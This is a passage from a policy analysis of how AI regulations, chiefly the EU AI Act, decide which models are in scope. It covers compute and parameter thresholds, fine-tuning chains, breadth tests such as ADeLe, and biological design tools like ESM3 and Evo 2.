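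The developer's settings are therefore not a reliable basis for predicting what an open model will do when other people run it. An authority could assume that someone will always use the extra compute, but that amounts to dividing the threshold by 100 for every open model. In the EU the threshold would become 10^23, and Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above that level at the end of 2024.

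Tools also make a model more capable without further training. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's model access to other software and makes it a much better programmer. Users can attach their own tools to an open model.

### Chains of small modifications

Under the Commission's guidelines, anything the original developer does to a model after pre-training begins is part of the same model, so its compute adds to the model's total. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes its provider, the AI Act's term for whoever is legally responsible for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

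An earlier draft from April 2025 set a fixed threshold of about 3×10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission switched to a relative one because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Its *General FAQ* says that most people who fine-tune models will have no duties as providers, and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

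A third of Model 1's compute is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, so somebody could use more compute to modify Model 1 than the EU's threshold for a new model with systemic risk and still not become the modified model's provider.

The rule also does not clearly add up modifications by different people. Suppose eight unconnected groups modify Model 2 in turn, each using 9×10^23 FLOP, or 30 per cent of the original compute. Training the final model has taken 1.02×10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the systemic-risk threshold, but no group has crossed the one-third threshold, and their work is not part of the original developer's model. The Commission could still step in, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

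Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a stricter rule for the US, which would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute "in one instance or in the aggregate". The figure comes from published experiments on how prediction error falls as compute grows. In those experiments 14.4 per cent more compute reduced the error by 2 per cent, the smallest improvement confidently distinguishable from chance. Under this rule the first of the eight groups would already exceed the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos chose not to count all fine-tuning because regulators could not keep track of it all. At the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

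But a modification can use well below 15 per cent of the original compute and still matter. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one technique that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest testing the original and modified models on the same questions and comparing their behaviour. This would catch a small modification with a large effect if the tests covered the right subject. They leave it to policymakers to decide how large a difference makes a new model, and they know of no technique for developers to predict how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour.

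### The dispute over compute as a first filter

Drawing on an essay by Sara Hooker, then head of the company's research lab, Cohere's paper argues that thresholds work well in medicine and aviation because the quantity measured there has a direct and well-understood connection to harm. For example, a low birth weight puts a baby at risk. AI thresholds rely on two weaker connections, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. Risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use the model. Cohere added that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, a claim that was out of date within months. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, also ask the EU to reconsider its thresholds, because distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models may soon make compute a poor guide to risk. Cohere sells AI models,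 and Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of the paper by Meyers and colleagues.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends compute as the best first filter available, because it rises with capability and an authority can check it early. (Heim also co-wrote the JRC study of the same name.) Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a first filter, regulators would have to run expensive tests on every new model, most of which could not be dangerous, and that startups would suffer most. It recommends testing every model above the threshold and restricting only those that fail.

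Pistillo and Villalobos also view compute as a filter, and they propose their repairs to improve it. The table shows the repairs applied to Models 1 and 2, which are both hazardous by stipulation, assuming that the authority knows all the facts.

| Rule | Caught with the EU's threshold (10^25) | Caught with the US states' threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | Model 1 | Neither |
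| Student covered if its teacher is above the threshold | Models 1 and 2 | Neither |
| Threshold ten times lower for distilled models | Models 1 and 2 | Neither |
| Threshold 100 times lower for all open models | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1 and 2 |

Heim and Koessler's approach works well for Model 1 in the EU. The filter flags the model, a test shows that it is dangerous, and the authority withholds permission to publish. If the test had shown it to be harmless, the developer would have lost some time and money. The test corrects the filter's false alarms, which largely answers Cohere's complaint that thresholds burden large models that are no riskier than small ones.

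The second stage cannot catch hazardous models that the threshold misses, because a model below the threshold never reaches it. Model 2 was trained with less than a tenth of Model 1's compute and is also hazardous, and without a repair nobody would test it before its developer published the weights. Hooker and Cohere are right about this model. The distillation repairs deal with it in the EU if the developer admits using a teacher. Both repairs fail in the US states. The first fails because Model 1 is under the threshold, and the second because Model 2 is below even the lowered figure of 10^25.

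The strongest defence of the filter is that new dangers tend to appear first in the largest models. If the authority tests Model 1 and finds that it can help with biological harm, it can start looking for the same capability in smaller models. Transformer's article argues that dangers appear first in the largest models, but expressly leaves aside what to do when the capability spreads to smaller ones. That question is the larger part of the problem for decisions about open weights, since smaller models are the ones most people can afford to run.

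Transformer also suggests covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a clause would also solve the problem of drift, because the capability level would stay fixed as the compute needed to reach it fell. But the authority would then have to measure general performance, and the compute figure would be little more than a reference point.

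### Average performance and single tasks

Pre-training compute is a good predictor of how well a language model predicts the next word. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 models in which the larger training runs clearly did better. Compute is less closely related to average performance over many tasks, though still closely enough to forecast benchmark results. They conclude that compute does not reliably predict performance on an individual task, and that the choice of post-training technique may matter more. Cohere cites research in which performance on some tasks got worse as training compute increased.

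Hazard depends on a few particular tasks, such as working out why a virus culture keeps failing. Suppose an authority tests a model on 100 tasks, only one dangerous. If fine-tuning raises the score on that task from 20 to 80 per cent and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises by 0.6 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise. An estimate of average ability based on compute would be even less likely to show the change.

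General ability still matters because making a weapon takes many skills, so a model that is good at nearly everything is more likely to be able to help. Model 1's compute is therefore a reason to test it. The developer of Model 2 kept the dangerous part of Model 1's ability and could have given up much of the rest, so Model 2's compute is very little evidence of whether it is dangerous.

These corrections have the same weakness. Pistillo and Villalobos base the 15 per cent rule on average prediction error. They estimate that extra compute at the time of use can substitute for at most about a 100-fold increase in training compute on most tasks, but up to a 10,000-fold increase in mathematics and coding. An authority could correct a model's compute figure for every technique in this section and still not know which limit applies to troubleshooting a virus culture.

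## Parameter counts and tests of breadth

Authorities usually have to rely on the developer's report of how much compute went into training a model, but the finished model can provide other evidence. Its parameter count is the easiest to check. Testing how well it does at several different kinds of thinking takes longer but comes closer to what "general" means.

### Counting parameters

A short program can count a model's parameters in seconds by adding up the sizes of the tables of numbers in its weights file. The file's size also gives a good estimate. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes. The developer chooses the parameter count before training starts and could still give the authority a false figure, but anyone who downloaded the model could detect it.

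Recital 98 of the AI Act treats models "with at least a billion of parameters" as general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting hidden parts of the data, without labels from people. The Commission's guidelines use training compute instead, which can give a different result. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's worked example exceeds the recital's figure but falls short of the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The recital does not specify whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only those used for each token.

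A billion parameters is small for a language model but large for some other kinds of model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an experiment in which people recognised fakes made by StyleGAN2, an image generator with under a billion parameters, only about 60 per cent of the time. People recognised synthetic speech about as often when it came from programs such as MelGAN, which has fewer than 10 million parameters.

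Puri, of the American research institute RAND, also measured how quickly small language models are improving, using data on more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard. Each model has an average score over six tests of reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that had reached a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35 per cent, this size dropped about tenfold in a year. The trend was similar on each test separately. Meta's Llama models of all sizes also improved, and their averages converged at around 45 per cent.

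Puri warns that developers may have tuned some models to do well on these tests without making them more useful, so the real fall in size may be smaller. But a threshold would have to drop very quickly even if the figure were only half right. If an authority set a limit at 30 billion parameters, the size of Model 2, and lowered it tenfold a year to keep up, the limit would reach 2 billion after about 14 months and start to cover Model 3, the harmless speech transcriber.

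Puri found a similar problem with limits on the compute used to run models. Ordinary work such as transcribing customer calls or predicting protein structures took more compute than any of the simulated disinformation, voice-cloning and fraud campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary work.

### Testing breadth directly

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do. The model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the JRC, turned this definition into a test. The authority would:

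1. Exclude any model that cannot take instructions for varied tasks. The instructions may be text, speech or a few worked examples.
2. Give the model a large set of questions, each annotated with how much it demands of four abilities.
3. Find, for each ability, the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. That level is its score.
4. Combine the four scores into one.
5. Compare the result with a cut-off.

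The four abilities are attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden and colleagues chose them from a list of 14, which draws on the theory of human intelligence behind many IQ tests. They left out abilities such as planning and understanding other people's minds, and accept that a different selection could be defensible.

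For the annotations they recommend ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, each with levels from 0 to 5 and examples of every level. For scientific knowledge, the levels run from primary school to graduate study. A puzzle about which As are Bs might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds. OpenAI's GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks.

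To check the annotations, five of the authors rated samples of the questions. Their average agreement with each other was 0.83 on a scale where 0.7 is good, and GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings they settled on was 0.86. Outside inspectors might agree less, since these five helped develop the method.

Step 3 needs care because most questions make several kinds of demand at once. A model may fail a hard logic question because the language is difficult, for example. When ADeLe scores an ability at a given level, it therefore discards every question that makes a higher demand of another kind. It then plots the success rate against the level and fits a curve. A model that succeeds on 94 per cent of level 2 questions, 80 per cent at level 3, 50 per cent at level 4 and 20 per cent at level 5 scores 4, the level at which it succeeds half the time.

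This score is better than an ordinary percentage because it does not depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama 3.1 405B got 62 per cent right and scored 4.3 on questions that mainly tested knowledge of natural science. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding many copies of the hardest questions would push the percentage below 40 but leave the score unchanged.

The scores also help to predict which questions a model will get right. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, a simple predictor using only the annotations could tell which was which about 84 per cent of the time, falling to 75 per cent on benchmarks it had not seen before. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*.

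### Bigger models with lower scores

Burden and colleagues applied the test to 15 models. The table shows seven of them, with the arithmetic mean of their scores. The distilled models are small Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba that learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Parameters | Average score | In scope at a cut-off of 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-002 | 175 billion | 0.90 | No |
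| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 1.61 | No |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 3.68 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.73 | No |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 3.90 | No |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 4.40 | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | Not published | 5.33 | Yes |

Parameter count ranks models correctly within a family. The five Llama models score from 1.61 at 1 billion parameters to 3.73 at 405 billion, with diminishing gains at the top. Comparing models from different families by size can be badly misleading. The 32-billion model easily beats the 405-billion Llama model, and the 7-billion model almost equals that Llama model. Davinci-002 is an extreme case, partly because OpenAI never trained it to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that it often repeated the question instead of answering it.

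The comparison is somewhat unfair to large models, though, because none of the four abilities is knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on size, whereas logical and quantitative reasoning clearly improve with reasoning training. The 32-billion-parameter model probably knows fewer facts than Llama 3.1 405B. Some of the missing facts would matter for biological harm, and a user could supply them only by knowing what to look for.

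Burden and colleagues do not recommend a cut-off, but they write that 4.0 seems to capture the models that people intuitively think of as general, such as GPT-4o. In their own table, however, GPT-4o falls below 4.0 on all three means, with 3.90 (arithmetic), 3.87 (geometric) and 3.84 (harmonic). Rounding 3.90 up to 4 would not help much, because rounding would also bring in Llama 3.1 405B and the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. A cut-off of 3.75 would include GPT-4o and exclude Llama 3.1 405B by 0.02.

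### How the averaging rule decides

The choice between the three means made little difference to most of the 15 models, because their scores were similar in all four abilities. Burden and colleagues therefore suggest that the arithmetic mean, the simplest, may be good enough. The choice matters much more for a model with uneven scores, such as 6, 6, 6 and 1.

Arithmetic mean: (6 + 6 + 6 + 1) ÷ 4 = 4.75

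Geometric mean: the fourth root of 6 × 6 × 6 × 1 ≈ 3.83

Harmonic mean: 4 ÷ (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/1) ≈ 2.67

With a cut-off of 4.0, the model is in scope under the arithmetic mean but not under the other two. Burden and colleagues also consider counting how many abilities reach the cut-off. The model would be in scope if three of the four abilities had to reach it, but not if all four did.

Under the harmonic mean, a model that scores 1 in any ability can never reach 4.0, because the fractions in the brackets then add up to more than 1, and 4 divided by their sum is less than 4. Raising the weakest score from 1 to 2 would bring the average to exactly 4.0. A developer could therefore stay out of scope by neglecting one ability, and users might hardly notice. If that ability were attention and search, users could give the model short passages instead of long documents, or connect it to a search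 tool.

Burden and colleagues recommend the geometric or harmonic mean to an authority that wants to be more cautious about calling a model general, and so about placing duties on developers. For decisions about publishing weights, failing to identify a general model is the worse error, so the arithmetic mean is the more cautious choice.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how close a model comes to a well-educated adult across ten abilities, and scores GPT-5 at 57 per cent. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the score from the same ten abilities and got 58 with the arithmetic mean, 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. The last two were so low because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. To get 16, Fourati replaced that zero with a tiny positive number, since a geometric mean that includes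 a zero is always zero.

Fourati argues that a model with a crippling weakness is not really general, and would average the scores produced by the whole range of means from arithmetic to harmonic. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24 per cent. The method is a reasonable way to measure progress towards human-like intelligence but a poor safety rule, because GPT-5's inability to store memories did not make its advice on chemistry or biology any less useful.

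### Problems with the scores themselves

Averaging scores across abilities makes little sense unless a score of 4 means the same thing for each one. Burden and colleagues propose basing the scale on human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. They acknowledge that checking the top level directly would mean testing around 100,000 people, and suggest either testing people on easier questions and extrapolating, or recruiting experts for the hard ones. The scale also depends on who is tested, since graduates and the general public would give very different baselines.

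In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) collected results from school and reasoning tests, then asked language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do on the same questions. To check the method, they had the models predict a full group's results from those of part of the group. The predictions were off by about 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles, but by 12 to 16 points on an international school test.

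ADeLe assumes that with each step up a scale, a tenth as many people can answer a question. Romero and colleagues estimated that the true factor was about 17 for attention and close to 1 for comprehension, two of the four abilities in the JRC test. If they are right, going from level 2 to level 4 in attention cuts the number of people who succeed by a factor of nearly 300, while the same two steps in comprehension hardly change it. Averaging the two scores would then combine steps of very different difficulty. But the estimates are rough, and *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which used some of the same data, concluded that the extrapolation to the world's population was too fragile to rely on.

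*Tracking AI progress* found two other weaknesses. The best of the 21 models it covers now score above 5 on every ability, so a cut-off of 4.0 would include all the leading models. ADeLe has no questions above level 5, so a score of 6, like those in the invented profile, is extrapolated, and an authority that wanted a much higher cut-off would first need harder questions.

The other weakness is that ADeLe measures models with uneven abilities least well, and the averaging rule matters most for these models. Suppose a model scores 6 in mathematics and 1 in natural science, and it fails a question that demands level 4 mathematics and level 3 science. The model failed because of the science, but ADeLe counts this as a failure in mathematics and leaves the question out when it scores science.

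Contamination is a further problem, because a model that saw the test questions during training may have memorised the answers. ADeLe rates how unlikely each question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, which helps to explain suspicious successes. But its questions come from benchmarks that were already public in December 2024, so any developer training a model since then could have included them in the training data, by accident or on purpose. Burden and colleagues recommend replacing the questions regularly and testing under controlled conditions, partly to make it harder for a developer to make a model score badly on purpose.

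### Other measures of breadth

All this takes a lot more work than counting parameters. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the JRC, proposes a simpler test for the AI Act's higher category, models with systemic risk. The test combines a model's results on well-known benchmarks into a weighted total and compares it with the total of a reference model, GPT-4o in the paper's example.

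In the example, the authority multiplies four test scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, by different weights. The weights are 3.27 for the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond; 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; 2.30 for the difficult mathematics of MATH level 5; and 1.98 for the programming test HumanEval. The authority then adds up the results and subtracts 5.25.

The weights come from a statistical method that looks for the single factor that best explains differences between models. Testing would happen in stages, and a model that scored below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues would leave out or shorten any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run.

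The test would be cheap, but mistakes in running it could be serious. DeepSeek-R1 came third from bottom out of 33 models because it often reached its output limit before giving an answer. Its score of 50 per cent on MMLU-Pro would have ended the process at the first stage. In the study by Burden and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was among the best. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that their setup for R1 was broken and that the example is only a proof of concept. Still, an authority that relied on the result would have let a strong model through.

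Small differences near the line also matter. GPT-4o's total was 0.99 and Mistral Large's was 0.94. Another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond would have put Mistral Large above the reference. When Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors of around 5 points to every result, only 23 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places. That is reassuring about the method, but less so for a developer whose model is in one of those pairs. An authority could examine every model close to the line more carefully, though this would take more work.

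The benchmarks and the threshold would be reviewed every six months. Hidden questions would reduce contamination, but developers need public ones to test their own models.

Other measures appeared in 2025 and 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The ADeLe Team, which is promoting its own method, objects that scores on this scale shift whenever someone adds new models or benchmarks. If a law used such an index, a model's legal status could change because another company had released a model. The team also found that nine of the 14 benchmarks it examined tested none of their intended abilities well. The OECD has published scales too, but experts assign the levels by judgement and not from test results.

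*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2026) concludes that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human thinking or reliably compare models with people, and it offers another list of abilities to test. With several competing lists, an authority would have to defend its choice of abilities as well as its cut-off.

### The four invented models

The table applies three parameter limits and the breadth test to the invented models, of which only Model 3 is harmless.

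| Rule | Model 1 (400 billion) | Model 2 (30 billion) | Model 3 (2 billion) | Model 4 (10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 billion parameters | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted (false alarm) | Restricted |
| At least 5 billion parameters | Restricted | Restricted | Free | Restricted |
| At least 100 billion parameters | Restricted | Free (miss) | Free | Free (miss) |
| Breadth test, cut-off of 4.0 | Restricted | Depends on its weakest ability | Free | Free (miss) |

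A limit of 5 billion parameters sorts all four models correctly, but by luck, since the number has no connection with biology. The limit works only because the transcriber happens to be smaller than the genome design tool. If the transcriber had 12 billion parameters, or the genome tool had 3 billion, the limit would get that model wrong.

The breadth test correctly excludes Model 3, because a transcriber cannot take instructions for other tasks. It also excludes Model 4, even though that model is hazardous. Model 1 is a large general chat model and would probably score well on all four abilities.

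Model 2 is the hard case. If its developer distilled it as DeepSeek did the Qwen models, it could have a high and fairly even profile, and the test would catch it even though a limit of 100 billion parameters would not. But if the developer kept the skills that matter for biology and sacrificed one of the others, Model 2 could have a profile like 6, 6, 6 and 1. It would then be in scope under the arithmetic mean but free to publish under the harmonic mean, though the choice of mean would not change how useful it was to someone trying to make a weapon.

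## Narrow but dangerous tools, and rules based on training data

Model 4, the invented genome design tool, is small compared with a leading chat model and falls outside the breadth test. These measures correctly classify it as narrow, but they indicate how many kinds of task a model can do, and somebody who wants to cause harm may need only one. If the developer used better data to make Model 4 twice as good at designing genomes, the model's parameter count and compute could stay the same, and the breadth test would still exclude it.

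### What biological design tools do

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and DNA is a chain of four chemical units. Biologists write both as strings of letters, so developers can train models on them much as they do on text. A protein model is trained to predict hidden amino acids, and in the process it learns the patterns that natural proteins follow.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 survey of nearly a hundred such models, describes their uses. Some predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Others propose new proteins to fit a specification, estimate how strongly two molecules will bind, or find the stretches of DNA that control genes. A few are general within biology. Developers train these on huge collections of unlabelled sequences, and others adapt them to particular jobs. The categories overlap because researchers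 often repurpose tools. For example, they adapted AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind built to predict protein shapes, to judge whether small changes in human proteins matter.

ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, models a protein's sequence, shape and function together. The user supplies what they know about the protein they want, and the model fills in the rest. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre, analyses and generates DNA sequences. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. They published the weights, code and data.

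Scientists use such tools to look for drugs, vaccines and better crops, but a tool that can design for a useful property might also be able to design for a harmful one. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, says that chatbots might help a novice do what experts can already do, whereas some biological tools could extend what experts can do. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, similarly distinguishes models that could lead to more attacks from models that could make an attack much worse.

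Researchers disagree about how much of this danger is real today. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) cites one group that thinks current tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, and others who expect AI to help attackers significantly. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that the risk depends on the user's expertise, intentions and access to a laboratory. A design tool on its own is therefore of little use to most people, but that may be changing, because general AI agents can now operate specialised software for users who could not. A tool whose weights are already public could therefore become more dangerous as agents improve, even if nobody changes the tool. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, focuses on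 tools for biological design and engineering, especially when agents use them, and stresses that not all biological tools carry the same risk.

### How little compute they need

The table sets some well-known biological models beside Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open chat model of 2024.

| Model | What it works on | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 15B | Proteins | 15 billion | 10^22 or more |
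| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 100 billion | 6×10^23 |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 98 billion | About 10^24 |
| Evo 2, larger version | DNA | 40 billion | About 2.2×10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Text | 405 billion | 3.8×10^25 |

The Evo 2 figure comes from multiplying parameters by tokens by six. It is rough because this formula suits a different network design, though for xTrimoPGLM the formula gives exactly the figure that Epoch AI reports. AlphaFold would be near the top of the table, at about 10^22, based on Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, which puts Evo 2's compute at about 150 times AlphaFold's.

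All of these biological models were trained with far less compute than the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, and most others used even less. In a 2026 survey, Epoch AI found reported training compute ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, with the largest biological training runs about a hundred times smaller than those of leading chat models. More specialised tools tend to use less. In an earlier dataset, Epoch AI found that the top protein language models used about ten times as much compute as the top specialised tools, such as shape predictors.

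An authority could lower its compute threshold for biological models, but compute is a worse guide for them than for chat models. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power, and that compute might matter even less for the abilities that people could misuse. The amount of compute used is also often unknown. Only 163 of the 361 models in the earlier dataset had a compute estimate, and only a small subset did in the later survey.

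### The EU's language condition

Training Evo 2 took about 22 times the 10^23 FLOP in the European Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. But Evo 2 does not meet the criterion, because it generates only DNA and the criterion also requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text. A law firm update from July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), describes the same criterion.

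The European Commission explains that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. It also wanted a criterion that many developers could check easily. The criterion is sensible for measuring generality. A speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP meets it, but the Commission excludes the transcriber because it is narrow. Evo 2 does many jobs within biology but doesn't meet the criterion, so it is out of scope from the start.

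A clause in the guidelines excludes models that meet the criterion but "exceptionally" lack generality, and includes models that fail it but exceptionally display generality. The European Commission gives six examples of models excluded because they are narrow, including the transcriber and a music generator, but no example of a non-language model that is in scope. Qureshi and colleagues think another of the Commission's out-of-scope examples, a model of weather or physical systems, comes close to describing ESM3. The Commission's reasoning for that example depends partly on the model being narrow, so a versatile protein model might still qualify.

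The exclusion matters because the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce dangers such as biological weapons apply only to models with systemic risk, and only a general-purpose model can have that status. Yet the legislators evidently had biology in mind. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act's annex of criteria for designating systemic-risk models gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output, and that a recital mentions lower barriers to weapons development. The criteria for judging danger therefore cover biological models, but the Commission cannot apply them until it has decided that a model is general-purpose.

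### Proposals for closing the gap

Hopkins makes the simplest proposal, which is for the Commission to announce that protein and DNA sequences count as language. The guidelines never specify human language, and ESM3 reads and writes strings of symbols that carry meaning. But Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission's reasons for the language condition suggest that it meant human language. The change would also be hard to limit to biology, because chess games can be written in symbols too, and the guidelines treat a chess model as out of scope.

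Hopkins also suggests using the exception for models that show significant generality without meeting the criterion. ESM3 can do several kinds of tasks in protein science, and the output of one biological tool often becomes the input of another. She proposes that the Commission publish a standard for generality within biology, because deciding case by case would miss any model that nobody brought to its attention. Qureshi and colleagues include a similar test among their possible revisions to the guidelines, which the Commission could make without new legislation.

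These changes would make a large protein model general-purpose but would not give it systemic-risk status. The automatic presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP, and Evo 2 used less than a quarter of that. The Commission would still have to designate each model individually, based on its capabilities. A test of generality within biology would also miss the narrowest tools, which could be among the most dangerous if they do one harmful thing very well.

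Even if proteins counted as language, the EU's criterion would probably exclude the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues focus on this version because anyone can download it, and give its training compute as 1.07×10^24 FLOP. That figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, to which Hopkins attributes 10^24. With the 771 billion training tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, the formula gives about 6.5×10^21 FLOP for the small model, well below the EU's threshold of 10^23. It gives about 4.5×10^23 for the large one, which is above the threshold but available only through the company's servers.

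Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission's easiest short-term option is to read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 directly as a systemic risk, though they also want the guidelines revised. They also propose amending the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the annex's criteria, general-purpose or not. This would take years of legislation, but it is the only remedy they propose within the Act that would let the Commission judge a tool like Model 4 by its hazard without first calling it general. Outside the Act, the EU could add the weights of biological models to its list of exports with military uses. Qureshi and colleagues concede that export rules would do little about people already inside the EU.

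### Two surveys of safeguards

Developers rarely add safeguards to biological models. Villalobos and Atanasov, of Epoch AI, reported in 2025 that fewer than 3 per cent of the more than 360 models in their dataset had any safeguard, counting filtering of training data, risk evaluations, refusals of harmful requests and limits on access. They built the dataset from a systematic search of the literature since 2020, added older models of established significance, and gave priority to recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

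The 2026 survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Epoch AI searched three academic databases and found about 34,000 candidate papers. One language model discarded irrelevant papers, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and another extracted the details of each model in the remaining papers. Staff annotated the 72 most notable models by hand. The grant-maker Sentinel Bio funded both surveys.

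In this survey, 3.2 per cent of models had a documented safeguard, but more than half of those were leading chat models. Among the other models the share was 1.4 per cent, or fewer than 20 models. Only 2.5 per cent of all models had a documented risk assessment before release, and most of those were also chat models.

The two headline figures differ too much in coverage to show a trend. The later one may also be slightly low, because staff checked every entry where the software had found a safeguard, but where it had found none, they checked only the notable models. Epoch AI also had limited insight into what drug companies build in-house. A missing safeguard is not always a failing, since many of these tools design small drug molecules or do other work that may not need safeguards.

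About 23 per cent of the 1,196 models in the survey had open weights, and 253 were modified versions of existing models, including 58 protein models built on the ESM-2 family. Someone who modifies a published model can rely on the original developer for nearly all the compute and for any assessment.

### A lower threshold for biological data

If data limit what a biological model can do, an authority could judge the model by its training data instead of its size. Developers know what data they plan to use before training starts, so an authority could assess data as early as compute. Data also indicate hazard more directly, since a speech transcriber and a genome tool can use identical compute but learn from different material. Scientists are still debating how much ability a model loses when its developer leaves out hazardous data.

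Training data are harder to check than a parameter count because a weights file does not list what the model was trained on. Outsiders can inspect the data only if the developer publishes them, and 46 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey came with published data.

Executive Order 14110, which the United States issued in 2023 and later revoked, was an early attempt at a rule based on training data. It set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own conditions. Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected the training process and the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests, including tests related to biological weapons.

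The lower threshold separates Model 4 from Model 3 for a good reason, since only Model 4 learned mainly from genomes. But it would also apply to a harmless model of the same size that designs enzymes for washing powder. The developer of that model would only have had to file a report, a much smaller burden than if the threshold decided whether the weights could be published.

The threshold affected few models at first. In early 2024, Epoch AI found one model clearly over it, xTrimoPGLM-100B, and more than a dozen within a factor of ten below it. The order's duty to report models applied to "companies", while its duty to report large computing clusters also covered individuals and other organisations. Universities produced most of the biological models that Epoch AI later catalogued, so on a strict reading many developers did not have to report their models.

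The word "primarily" was the larger problem. Epoch AI gave the example of a developer who trains a large general model with 10^25 FLOP on about ten trillion tokens of text and adds every known protein sequence, about 7 billion of them. If each sequence took 300 tokens, the proteins would add about 2 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the total. The developer would not have to report the model, because it would not be primarily biological and would fall under the general threshold of 10^26. Yet it might match or exceed smaller biological models that did have to be reported. The language model Galactica-120B had already used more than 10^23 operations and learned partly from biological databases, which made up a minority of its data. It predated the order, so this was apparently not an attempt to evade the rule.

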